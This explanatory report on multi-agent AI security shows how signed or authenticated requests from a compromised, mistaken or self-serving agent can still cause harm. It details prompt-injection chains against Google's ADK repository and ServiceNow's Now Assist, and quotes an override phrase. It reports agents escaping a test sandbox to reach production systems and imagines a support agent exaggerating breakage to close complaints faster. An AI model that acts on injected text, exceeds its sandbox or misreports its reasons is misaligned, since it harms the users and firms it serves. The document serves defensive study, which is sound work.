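# Why a valid credential should not make another AI agent's instructions trustworthy

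## How AI agents pass instructions and prove who they are

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Companies increasingly run several agents together, so much of what an agent reads comes from other agents, including tasks, findings and requests for money or data. The software around the receiving agent typically checks who sent each message, using the same kinds of keys and tokens that protect ordinary web services. This check keeps out impostors but does not show whether the genuine sender has a good reason for its request. An agent that treats proof of identity as proof of a good reason can do damage on behalf of somebody it has never dealt with.

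### What an agent is and what it reads

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that an agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a human. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may notice that it doesn't know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, even though nobody scripted that step.

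Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach. Tools make a fooled model more dangerous because they let it do more than write something wrong. With a payment tool, for example, it can send money.

An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should act on, usually the operator that set it up and the user it is working for. Text from other parties usually reaches it too. Before each step, software joins the principals' instructions, the web pages and emails the agent has opened, and messages from other agents into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts what should come next. Developers put labels between the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are also part of the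 sequence, and the model has to learn to follow them.

Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a programmer can send a stranger's text to a database separately from the command, and the database engine will then never run that text as a command. Language models don't have this separation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also observes that generative models combine the data channel and the instruction channel. David C thinks developers may never fix this weakness completely. That is a judgment about how today's models work, not a proof, but it is a reason to be suspicious of a product that promises to "stop" these attacks.

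Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may have no access to the system and instead leaves the text in a web page, document or email that the agent will open while working. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. NIST adds that the victim of an indirect injection is often the system's own user. Indirect injection matters more here because an agent that reads strangers' documents and then writes to other agents can pass the attacker's instructions to parts of an organization that the attacker could not reach alone.

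### Orchestrators, subagents and peers

An orchestrator is an agent that hands out tasks, and a subagent is one that receives a task and reports back. OpenAI offers this as a feature called Multi-agent, in beta with its GPT-6.2 models among others. A developer sends one request, such as to review a code change for correctness, security and missing tests. The orchestrator, called the root agent, splits up the job, creates subagents, waits for their results and writes the final answer. Subagents can create their own subagents, so their names look like file paths. For example, `/root/reviewer/tester` is a subagent of `/root/reviewer`. By default, three subagents can be active at once, but OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many a run may create or how deep the tree may go. Every agent in the tree has the same tools, so a subagent created only to read web pages can use any tool the root agent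 can.

Messages between these agents reach the model as text. A few lines give the type of message, the recipient and the sender, followed by the word "Payload" and whatever the sending model wrote. OpenAI's servers carry the messages, so the sender line is presumably hard to fake, but the payload can include anything the sender copied from a page it was reading. The developer's application receives these messages in encrypted form, so the developer can trace who wrote to whom but can't read what they wrote.

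All the agents in that product run on one company's servers and share one model, but agents in other systems can be more separate. A peer agent is any other agent that sends messages to the agent under discussion, and it may belong to a different team or firm. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Schifter (2026) describes an assistant at the data company Eon in which a root agent picks from about twenty specialists inside the same service. Three more agents had to run outside it. One holds powerful credentials that the assistant should not have, and another follows a different release schedule. The third is any agent a customer connects, built by the customer's own staff on code Eon will never see.

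Two open standards cover most of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a folder of files. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another so that the first can delegate work to the second. Google published A2A in April 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the delegating agent cannot see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. Agents often use the two standards in sequence, accepting a job over A2A and then using MCP to reach the tools they need for it.

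An A2A exchange starts with an agent card, a file in which an agent's publisher lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must identify themselves. The requesting agent reads the card and sends a message, and the receiving agent either answers at once or opens a task and reports on its progress. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that each message has one of two roles, "user" if it comes from the requesting side and "agent" if it is a reply. A request written by another machine therefore has the same label as one written by a person. In the protocol, the label only shows which side sent the message, but a developer who passes the label unchanged to the model may be giving the other agent more authority than anyone intended.

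### Credentials, authentication and authorization

A credential is a key, token, signed document or account that shows who is making a request. NIST formally defines it as something that binds an identity to an authenticator, such as a secret key, that the owner possesses and controls. Authentication checks who sent a message, while authorization separately checks whether the requester may take a particular action for a particular purpose. When a hotel guest shows a passport, the clerk can confirm who the guest is but still has to look up which room the guest may enter.

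A2A keeps an agent's credential separate from its instructions. The protocol treats agents as standard enterprise applications (Red Hat Developer, 2025), and each request carries its credential in an HTTP header, the technical information sent before the request's content. In an example from the second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), one header line holds an access token, and the body holds an instruction to find a toll-free driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. Ordinary software can check the token without reading the body, so the result would be the same for any other instruction.

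Authorization is harder to automate at this point. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a receiving server to check on every operation that the caller has the right to perform it, but each agent's developers write the rules. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, notes in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that A2A tasks and messages have no standard field naming the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. If a rule allows refunds but forbids changes of bank details, something must first decide which of the two the caller is requesting.

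Some systems also use digital signatures. The sender's software computes a code from the message and a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the code and that nobody has altered the message since. A2A 1.0 defines such signatures for agent cards. Ghumare notes that a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but whoever reads the card must still decide whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key.

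### The refund request

An online shop might have two agents. The support agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and writes replies, but it cannot move money. When it concludes that the shop owes someone a refund, it sends a request to the payments agent, which can pay out from the shop's account. The request contains an order number, an amount, a destination and a short reason, and the support agent signs it with a private key issued by the shop. The payments agent's software verifies the signature before the agent acts.

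This is a sensible design. The agent that reads strangers' mail has no access to the money, and a thief who writes directly to the payments agent can't get a payment made without the key.

A request arrives to refund $480 for order 7731 to a card other than the one used to pay. The stated reason is that the item arrived broken. The request can be bad even though its signature is valid.

Perhaps an attacker compromised the support agent through prompt injection. The customer's email contained a paragraph in white text on a white background, made to look like a notice from the shop, with instructions to refund the full price of broken items to a card listed below and not to ask for a photograph. The support agent mistook the paragraph for shop policy. As usual, it wrote a request in its own words and signed it with its own key. The attacker didn't need to steal the key, because the support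 agent passed on the attacker's instruction under its own identity. If the payments agent pays, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone without its authority has tricked into using that authority.

Or the support agent may have made a mistake, with no attacker involved. Anthropic warns that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what their users want. Schifter describes a more mechanical error that users at Eon ran into. When an outside specialist failed, its error often arrived as an event with no text, which the framework could easily drop. The root agent then answered from whatever information it already had, without detecting the failure. Eon's engineers fixed this by turning every error into text, but the root agent then kept citing one old error on every later turn, and they had to fix that too. In the shop, the lookup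 of order 7731 fails silently, and the support agent requests the wrong amount in good faith because it takes the figure from a different purchase the customer mentioned.

Schifter's team also found that answers lost their provenance, the record of where they came from, as they passed between agents. A figure would arrive without the tables or definitions behind it, and the root agent would state it as fact. Eon wrote its own extension to A2A to send the query and its sources along with the answer. The payments agent has the same problem with the words "arrived broken", which may be based on a photograph, the customer's word, or no evidence.

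The last possibility is that the support agent is pursuing an aim of its own. No outsider has tampered with it, and it hasn't misunderstood anything. The aim can be an ordinary one, such as closing complaints quickly because the shop rates it on speed. Refunds close complaints quickly, and the payments agent has never turned down a request that mentioned breakage, so the support agent mentions breakage in its requests.

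There is some evidence that agents use methods their principals would reject. AGNTCY recounts an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents, told to solve a security benchmark, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment. They then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for anything that would help them finish. We therefore cannot assume that an agent given a legitimate task will use legitimate methods. But this was a test, not a commercial deployment, and breaking into servers is quite different from padding a refund claim, so the case does not show how often a support agent would act this way.

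In every version of the story, the payments agent receives a request with the right key, the usual format and a plausible reason. A request for a deserved refund would look the same. A longer key or a stricter signature check would not help, because the signature is genuine each time. The payments agent also can't refuse every such request, because some customers did receive broken goods and the shop wants to pay them. It knows who is asking. What else does it need to know before it sends the money, and where can it find that out if the support agent may have been fooled, mistaken or dishonest?

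## What a valid credential proves and what it leaves open

As long as the shop has kept the key secret, the signature on the refund request shows the payments agent that the support agent sent it and that nobody has since changed the amount or the card, which is enough to stop a lot of fraud.

Suppose the support agent sends 1,000 refund requests in a month, including 10 bad ones that attackers' emails led it to write. Outsiders without the key forge another 50. If the payments agent ignored signatures, it would process 1,050 requests, of which 60 (5.7%) are bad. Checking signatures removes the 50 forgeries but leaves the 10 bad requests that the support agent signed, which are 1% of the remaining 1,000. If each bad request is for $480, checking signatures cuts the shop's loss from $28,800 to $4,800.

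The signature check cannot reduce the remaining 1% chance that a request is bad. A check changes the odds only if proper and bad requests pass it at different rates. All 990 proper requests pass, but only 10 of the 60 bad ones do, so the check divides the odds that a request is bad by six, from 60:990 to 10:990. Injected requests that the support agent really sent pass at the same rate as proper ones, so repeating the check would leave the odds at 10:990.

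To do better, the shop needs a check that injected requests fail more often than proper ones, such as comparing the refund card with the card the customer paid with. If that stopped 9 of the 10 injected requests and also 10 proper ones, the share of bad requests would fall to 1 in 981, or about 0.1%, and ten honest customers would have to wait. The share could also rise, because thieves who can no longer forge requests may start writing emails to the support agent. If 10 of those emails work, 20 of 1,010 signed requests are bad.

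The shop would need signatures even if it had better checks. A rule that the support agent may request refunds of up to $500 is useless if anyone can pose as the support agent. After a theft, the signatures also show whose requests to examine and which key to cancel.

### Tokens and agent cards

Many systems send an access token with each request instead of signing the text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of credential that agents use and concludes that none is sufficient by itself.

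| Credential | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller has a secret string | Which program is using it, and for whom |
| OAuth access token | The caller has certain permissions on a certain service | Whether this action serves the task the user had in mind |
| OpenID Connect assertion | A particular person logged in | Whether that person approved this action |
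| Proof-of-possession token | The caller also has the matching key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless | Why the caller is using the token now |
| Workload identity | Which running program is calling | Which user and task the program is working for |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer made certain claims about the agent, its owner or its authority | Whether to trust the issuer, and whether the claims still hold |

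OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask users to give an app access to their account. It comes closest to showing what an agent is authorized to do, because its tokens list permissions, called scopes. But the scopes are broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which lets an agent send email without limiting the recipient, content or task. A scope for creating refunds would likewise cover refunds prompted by injected instructions as well as those customers are owed.

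Tying a token to a key makes theft harder, but Gallo (2026) points out in *Proof-of-Continuity* that such a token establishes who may use it, not whether a particular use follows from the request the holder is working on. If an agent issues one refund because of a real complaint and another because of instructions in a hidden paragraph, it presents the same token both times.

A2A's signed agent cards protect against a different attack, in which someone alters an agent's card or substitutes another. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that the attacker could then redirect requests to a different server, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

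Version 1.0.0 of the A2A Project's specification makes signing an agent's card optional. A publisher that signs its card first puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that any two programs compute the same bytes from the same card. The publisher then signs those bytes and attaches the signature with an identifier for the key. A client puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the card was signed with the matching private key.

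The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but doesn't require them to. It also allows a signature to include a web address where clients can fetch the public key. A client that accepted any address would accept a card that an impostor signed with their own key.

In A2A, the agent that receives requests publishes the card. The support agent could use a signed card to confirm that it had found the real payments agent. The card doesn't help the payments agent assess the refund request, which comes from the support agent. Its signature covers only the publisher's description of the agent, not the messages agents exchange later.

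A2A 1.0 lets an agent pause during a task to ask for authorization. The client that sent the task can supply it, ask a person or another agent, or pass the request back to whoever gave the client the task. AGNTCY notes that the specification deliberately leaves undefined what the authorization covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

The payments agent could use this feature to pause before refunding to an unfamiliar card, but its question would go to the support agent, which was deceived by the email. Unless the shop requires someone else to answer, the support agent can approve its own request.

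### Who speaks, who authorizes and who acts

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that a single signature can seem to settle at once. In its example, an agent delivers a message that a $100 expense claim has been approved, although the company's own record shows no approval. That agent is speaking. Authorization has to come from the people or programs that the company's policy names as approvers. Another agent acts by asking the payment tool to pay. One agent may have several of these roles, but having one does not give it the others, so an agent can deliver a signed approval without having any right to sign one.

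In the shop, the support agent sends refund instructions to the payments agent, which carries them out. Authorization should come from the shop's refund policy, which might allow refunds for broken goods to the card used to buy them. But the shop has set up its system so that the support agent's signature, which shows who sent the instruction, also counts as authorization. An attacker who fools the support agent therefore gets an instruction that is both validly signed and treated as authorized.

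*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats an authenticated source as one of four conditions for a safe action. The agent must also be pursuing a goal the user authorized, the action must serve that goal, and information must flow only where permissions allow. The same instruction to delete a file can be ordinary cleanup or sabotage.

These conditions require deciding what counts as the source. The refund request comes from an authenticated source if the payments agent looks only at the last sender, but the source would be a stranger if the agent could trace the instruction back to the customer's email. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would identify which inputs led an agent to act and where those inputs came from. They present these as theoretical requirements, because developers can only infer this information from the workings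 of a neural network.

### The confused deputy

Engineers had this problem long before language models. The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics for Tymshare in a file in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

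Nobody had impersonated the compiler, and its permission was genuine. Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and finds a problem with each. Refusing every file outside the customer's own directory would have blocked files that customers had good reasons to name. The compiler could not refuse SYSX, because the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a legitimate reason to send output there. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

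Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both names a file and grants access to it, so customers can hand over only access they already have.

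An AI agent has a harder version of the compiler's problem. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own instructions, whereas a language model receives the shop's policy and the customer's email in one sequence of text. The model therefore has to work out whose authority is behind each sentence.

Gallo gives a formal definition. Write a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), where *o* is an operation and *r* is a resource, such as (write, BILL). Priv(*p*) is the set of privileges that a party *p* has. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

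1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*), so the user lacks the privilege;
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*), so the deputy has it;
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, *D* carries out *o* on *r*.

The definition doesn't involve a false identity. Everybody can be exactly who they claim to be.

Gallo counts the operations that someone has a right to cause among their privileges, along with those they can perform directly. Otherwise every refund would make the payments agent a confused deputy, because the customer's complaint causes a payment from the shop's account that the customer can't make directly. A customer with a broken kettle has a right to cause a refund to the original card, but an attacker has no right to cause a payment to a different one. Whether the payments agent has become a confused deputy therefore depends on whether the kettle is broken, which card receives the money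 and what the shop's policy allows, and the signature can't establish any of these.

The attacker in the refund story also never writes to the payments agent. The support agent is the first deputy, and it misuses its privilege to sign refund requests. The payments agent becomes the second when it acts on the signed request.

This definition doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in the shop. When the support agent looks up the wrong purchase, no outsider has asked it for anything. When it exaggerates breakage to close complaints faster, it misuses its authority for its own ends. A perfect defence against confused deputies would still let both requests through.

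### How an invoice summary becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues give an example with more agents. A user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. The orchestrator reads an outsider's message containing a request to forward data or make a payment. It passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user gave permission only to read. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays. The service behind the tool can confirm who is calling, but it can't determine that text in an email led the orchestrator to exceed the user's instructions.

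Every identity in this chain is real. The user started the task, the orchestrator sent the request, and the finance subagent was allowed to use the payment tool. But the permission was only to read invoices, and the subagent made a payment because the orchestrator left out that limit when it passed on the work.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system needs to track both delegation (who gave authority to whom) and provenance (where each piece of text came from). The delegation record would show that the user authorized only reading. The provenance record would show that the instruction to pay came from the inbox. Either record would have given the payment service a reason to refuse, but the service received only the credential. They want software outside the model to check both records every time an agent calls a tool.

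The inbox appears in both records because the orchestrator needs permission to open it and then reads text from strangers. Permission to read can therefore be dangerous even when the user grants it properly and the agent stays within it.

### Testing routing, authorization and execution separately

Zhu and colleagues turn their three questions into a model that they can test. It records which agents can deliver messages to which others, which groups of signers can approve each action, and which agents can ask a tool to carry it out. The tool may demand a proof of approval before it acts. For an action *x* and a proof π, the rule is:

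Verify(π) = 1 if Bind(π) and Fresh(π) hold, and *Q* ⊆ *S*(π) for some *Q* in *𝒬*ₓ

*S*(π) is the set of signers whose genuine signatures are in the proof, and *𝒬*ₓ lists the groups that can approve *x*. Bind requires the signatures to cover this exact claim and action, and Fresh requires the proof to be recent enough. The rule doesn't test whether the claim is true.

The researchers then define the authority cut, the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a valid proof of a false claim:

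κ(*x*) = min |*Q*| over all *Q* in *𝒬*ₓ

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a payment approved. It is 1 if any one signer can approve the payment, and 2 if the policy requires any two of three signers. This assumes that each signer controls its own key and that honest signers don't sign false claims without support. A support agent that signs whatever an email tells it to sign counts as compromised, even if its key never leaked. Requiring a second agent's signature would raise the cut to 2 on paper, but if both agents read the same email, one paragraph hidden in it might fool them both.

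The researchers wrote artificial tasks in pairs, with the same claim true in one task and false in the other. The model couldn't see the official record, so it couldn't tell the two tasks apart. The experiments therefore measured how much a model relied on a claim, and they can't show how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick, but several experiments produced usable results for only some of them.

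#### How models responded to signs of identity

Proof of delegated authority made two models more willing to act without making them more accurate. In an experiment with 24 tasks, the share of false claims that Claude chose to act on was 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points higher with this proof than with unsigned claims, and Nemotron's was 33.3 to 37.5 points higher. Both models also acted on more of the true claims, by similar amounts. The proof combined a verified identity with a grant of authority, so we can't tell which of them caused the increases.

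A newer experiment tested signs of identity without granting any authority. It used 60 pairs of tasks and 1,800 model calls. The percentages below show how often each model chose the protected action, first when the claim was false and then when it was true.

| What accompanied the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 95.0 |
| Words claiming authority | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
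| A verified identity | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Identity information that was out of date or out of scope | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46.7 / 48.3 |
| Metadata that gave no authority | 0 / 0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 95.0 / 98.3 |

Claude never acted, and Llama nearly always did unless the identity information was out of date or out of scope. Nemotron stopped acting when it saw a verified identity, even when the claims were true, but acted more often when it saw irrelevant metadata. It may have been reacting to the format, so its result for verified identities is hard to interpret. Developers can't assume that a model will use a sender's verified identity sensibly.

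#### How the route affected the message

A message's route made little difference when the wording stayed the same. Across 120 tasks and 12,480 calls, none of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, defined in the study as a difference of at least 10 points with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

Larger differences appeared when agents along the way could rewrite the message. Under one approval policy, switching between two routes lowered the rate of false payments and other false-claim actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points for Claude. It raised the rate by 6.7 points for Llama and made no difference for Nemotron. The routes differed in several ways, so these differences can't be attributed to rewriting alone. On one of the routes, valid proofs arrived intact at least 97.5% of the time even though agents could change the words around them, so an intact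 proof is weak evidence that the rest of the message is unchanged.

#### What models requested and what tools allowed

The researchers also gave each model 240 cases in which a false claim came with an invalid proof. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of cases, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1%, and Llama in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because the researchers had programmed it to reject every invalid proof, and no agent could bypass that check. The tool's 0% rate is therefore not evidence that the models had learned to recognize bad proofs.

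After each of the 257 rejections, the researchers showed the model the current official record and let it choose again. It chose a safe way to continue every time. The rejection itself may also have influenced the models, but the record gave them the fact that the original claim could not supply.

Models can notice some faults in a proof if the text shows them. In a separate experiment with ten kinds of altered proof, reusing an old proof reduced requests based on false claims by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. None of the other changes had a large effect in three or more models. A model can read an old date, but it can't verify a signature from a description, so ordinary software has to do that.

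#### False claims with valid proofs

The strict check offers no protection once an attacker controls enough signers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks, using policies that required one signer, two named signers, or any two of three. The tool carried out none of the actions based on false claims when the attacker controlled too few signers, and all of them when the attacker controlled enough. In the latter cases, the false claims had genuine signatures and recent proofs, and the policy allowed the actions.

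This result comes from one model because Claude and Nemotron failed a pilot test that required certain behaviour as well as correctly formatted answers. The researchers acknowledge that the test excluded some well-formed but cautious responses. The experiment therefore confirms how the check works but can't show how other models would behave.

An earlier experiment suggests that requiring more signers can also keep an agent from acting on true claims. When two of three signers had to approve, Claude acted on only 3.3% of false claims, even with two compromised signers, but it also acted on only 0.8% of true claims. A payments agent that behaved this way would rarely pay either attackers or customers.

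Zhu and colleagues suggest combining authentication of the sender, authorization for the specific action, and an independent check of the facts, but they did not test this combination. In the shop, the independent check would mean looking up order 7731 and the card used to pay for it in the shop's own records, without asking the support agent.

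## How systems that check only the sender let an attacker's instruction through

The payments agent in the shop is a language model, so it could in principle read a signed request and question it. Many systems instead leave the decision to ordinary software, which starts an agent or delivers a message whenever the request comes from the right account. An attacker can't persuade this software to break its rule, but may be able to persuade another agent to make the request, which the software will then let through. One of Google's public software projects had this weakness until the summer of 2026.

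### Two agents in Google's repository

Google develops its Agent Development Kit for Python, a set of building blocks for agents, in a public repository on GitHub. The repository holds the project's code and the discussion about it. Anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. GitHub can also run workflows, which are scripts that start automatically when something happens in the repository, such as someone posting a comment.

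*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report from the AI security company Pillar Security, describes two kinds of agent that Google ran through these workflows. A triage agent read new pull requests, including those from strangers, and could only look them up, label them and comment on them. A more powerful agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, reviewed code or followed whatever prompt a comment contained. Comments could start it only if they opened with a certain mention and came from an account with standing in the project, such as a member's or a collaborator's.

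The triage agent had such an account. It posted as adk-bot, which Google had set up as an ordinary user with collaborator status instead of as one of GitHub's separate bot identities. The agent used a personal access token, a long-lived credential that let it act as that user. This made the following attack possible:

1. An outsider opens a pull request and puts an instruction to the triage agent in the description.
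2. The triage agent follows the instruction and posts a comment that the attacker has composed.
3. A workflow sees the required opening and a collaborator's account, and starts the more powerful agent.
4. That agent takes the rest of the comment as its prompt.

The account check was correct, since adk-bot was a collaborator and had posted the comment. The maintainers presumably used collaborator status as a sign that a trusted person had decided to call the agent, but it was a poor sign in a repository where an agent that read strangers' text had the same status. A separate bot identity would have distinguished adk-bot from the people it worked for, and the same kind of check could then have kept it out.

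Lisichkin tested the chain in a laboratory copy of the setup, using one of Lisichkin's own accounts in place of adk-bot. The triage agent ignored the first attempts but complied once the request looked like a step in the contribution guidelines that its instructions told it to follow. Lisichkin doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. Another researcher had already made the triage agent in the live repository post a marker of the researcher's choosing. The evidence for the first two steps therefore comes directly from Google's own system, while the evidence for the rest comes from the copy.

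#### What the attacker could do next

Google meant the powerful agent to use only a fixed set of GitHub tools. But the agent's settings left out the list of permitted tools, and Lisichkin found that the agent could run any command on the runner, the temporary machine that GitHub provides for a workflow. An attacker could therefore obtain the token that GitHub had issued for the job.

That token could not change the project's code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker could use these permissions to fake an approval. The attacker would first make some honest contributions, then open a pull request that mixed a real fix with malicious code. After a maintainer's colleague had looked at it and asked for a review, the attacker would open a second pull request containing the injection. While processing the second pull request,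 the agent would use its token on the first. It would rewrite the colleague's comment to look like a request for an automated review, post a favourable review under the bot's name, and remove the request for a human review.

Lisichkin also staged this in the laboratory. The maintainer who then opened the pull request would see a comment under a colleague's real name and an approval from the project's real bot. The software had accepted an instruction because of the account it came from, and the attack would succeed if the maintainer trusted the comment and approval for the same reason.

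Google's security reward panel declined to pay for the report. It accepted that an attacker could take the token and tamper with a pull request, but pointed out that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change. Google doesn't reward reports of software supply chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention and confirmed in July that it had hardened the repository.

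That is a reasonable way to decide how much damage the flaw could have done, and Lisichkin agrees that the human review and other safeguards kept the repository from being compromised. But Google's reasoning depends on the maintainer noticing something wrong, and the attack would have tampered with the evidence the maintainer would have used.

### The second version

Lisichkin reported the first version on June 2, 2026, and a second on June 5. Google had added two more workflows to the repository over the weekend after the initial discovery. One ran an agent that analysed issues from outsiders and commented on some of them. The other ran an agent that wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request. Only a collaborator, member or maintainer could start the fixing agent, by commenting with a short command.

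The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot. An outsider with no standing in the project could open an issue containing an instruction, and the analysing agent could then post the command that started the fixing agent. The fixing agent would read the issue and all its comments, including the attacker's text.

The fixing agent could do more harm than the reviewing agent in the first version. Google had restricted it to commands that began with one of two programs and banned the characters used to chain commands. Lisichkin found three weaknesses in this filter. One of the permitted programs can start other programs. The filter didn't inspect files the agent wrote. And both permitted programs already carried adk-bot's token, so an attacker could misuse the token through commands the filter was designed to allow.

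The runner held that token, along with a Google API key and a key for a Google Cloud service account. Lisichkin made a video of the whole chain, from an issue to a token arriving at a server the attacker controlled.

It is unclear what an attacker could have done with the real token. The workflow's file declared permission to write to the repository's code, but that declaration applies only to the temporary token that GitHub issues for a job, and this workflow used adk-bot's long-lived token instead. Lisichkin could not establish that token's limits from public information, or tell whether an attacker could have used it to put code directly into the project's main branch. Lisichkin's timeline nevertheless describes the token as still "broadly scoped" on July 2, without explaining how anyone knew. Lisichkin thinks it was an older-style token, and GitHub shows the holder of such a token what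 it permits. The uncertainty therefore suggests that the demonstration did not capture the real token.

By July 2 the affected workflows were gone from the repository. On July 16 Google said the Cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, but belonged to a project that Google used only for managing GitHub. It also lowered its estimate of the harm, because code had to pass through an internal import and review before it reached Google's codebase. Google confirmed the fix on July 21. It had not decided on a reward for the second report when Lisichkin published in August.

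### Was it the first case in production?

Lisichkin calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Parts of this claim are well supported. Google was running the vulnerable workflows in a repository that many developers rely on, and acknowledged the weakness by fixing it. Outsiders were already trying to inject instructions there, and Lisichkin sent Google a log of their attempts.

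The word "exploitation" is harder to defend, because Lisichkin doesn't describe anyone running either chain from start to finish against Google's live repository, and nobody is known to have lost anything. More accurately, Pillar found a live system open to this attack and showed in a copy that the attack worked. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the case as an incident rather than just a hazard, on the grounds that the attack paths demonstrated harm. But an AI system generated that reasoning from news coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

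The claim to be first is also open to dispute, because AppOmni, another security company, had disclosed a similar problem nine months earlier. It concerned Now Assist, an AI product from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to automate IT support and other office work. Now Assist lets agents discover one another and work together. AppOmni found that the default settings group agents into teams, so agents could end up cooperating without anyone having planned it. An attacker's text reaches one agent, and that agent recruits another that can do what the attacker wants. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could use it to copy sensitive company data, change records and gain further privileges.

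Team membership in Now Assist works much like collaborator status in Google's repository. The software uses it to determine which agents may call on one another, but can't use it to determine whether a particular call began with an employee or an attacker. AppOmni says the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on.

Aaron Costello, who leads AppOmni's research on business software, said the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from the default configuration. ServiceNow agreed that the system was working as intended. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company did not change the product but described the risks more clearly in its documentation, which left customers to find and change the settings.

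ServiceNow responded differently to another problem that AppOmni reported in October 2025, a flaw that let an attacker impersonate other users and act in their place. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow patched the flaw, which nobody had seen attackers use. Both cases involve the same product and researchers, and in both an outsider could get the system to do things the outsider had no right to do. The impersonation case had an obvious defect to repair because the identity check had failed, whereas every agent in the other case was what it claimed to be.

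Pillar's claim to be first is consistent with the ServiceNow disclosure if it means the first documented case in one named organization's running system, because AppOmni's finding was about a product's default settings. Lisichkin's claim that nobody had seen this class of attack in real production systems before is much broader. Both companies also have products to sell, and AppOmni's write-up recommends its own monitoring product, AgentGuard, alongside changes to the settings. The responses of Google and ServiceNow confirm that the behaviour was real, but Pillar's and AppOmni's commercial interests are a reason to be careful with words like "first" and "alarming".

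### Instructions that arrive with the answer

In both of these cases the attacker's instruction travels in a request to a more powerful agent. It can also travel in the other direction. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which one agent asks another for help and the second agent sends back instructions.

The attack depends on a useful feature of A2A. An agent that takes on a task can come back with questions before it answers, and both agents keep track of the conversation. A malicious agent can use those extra turns for its own purposes:

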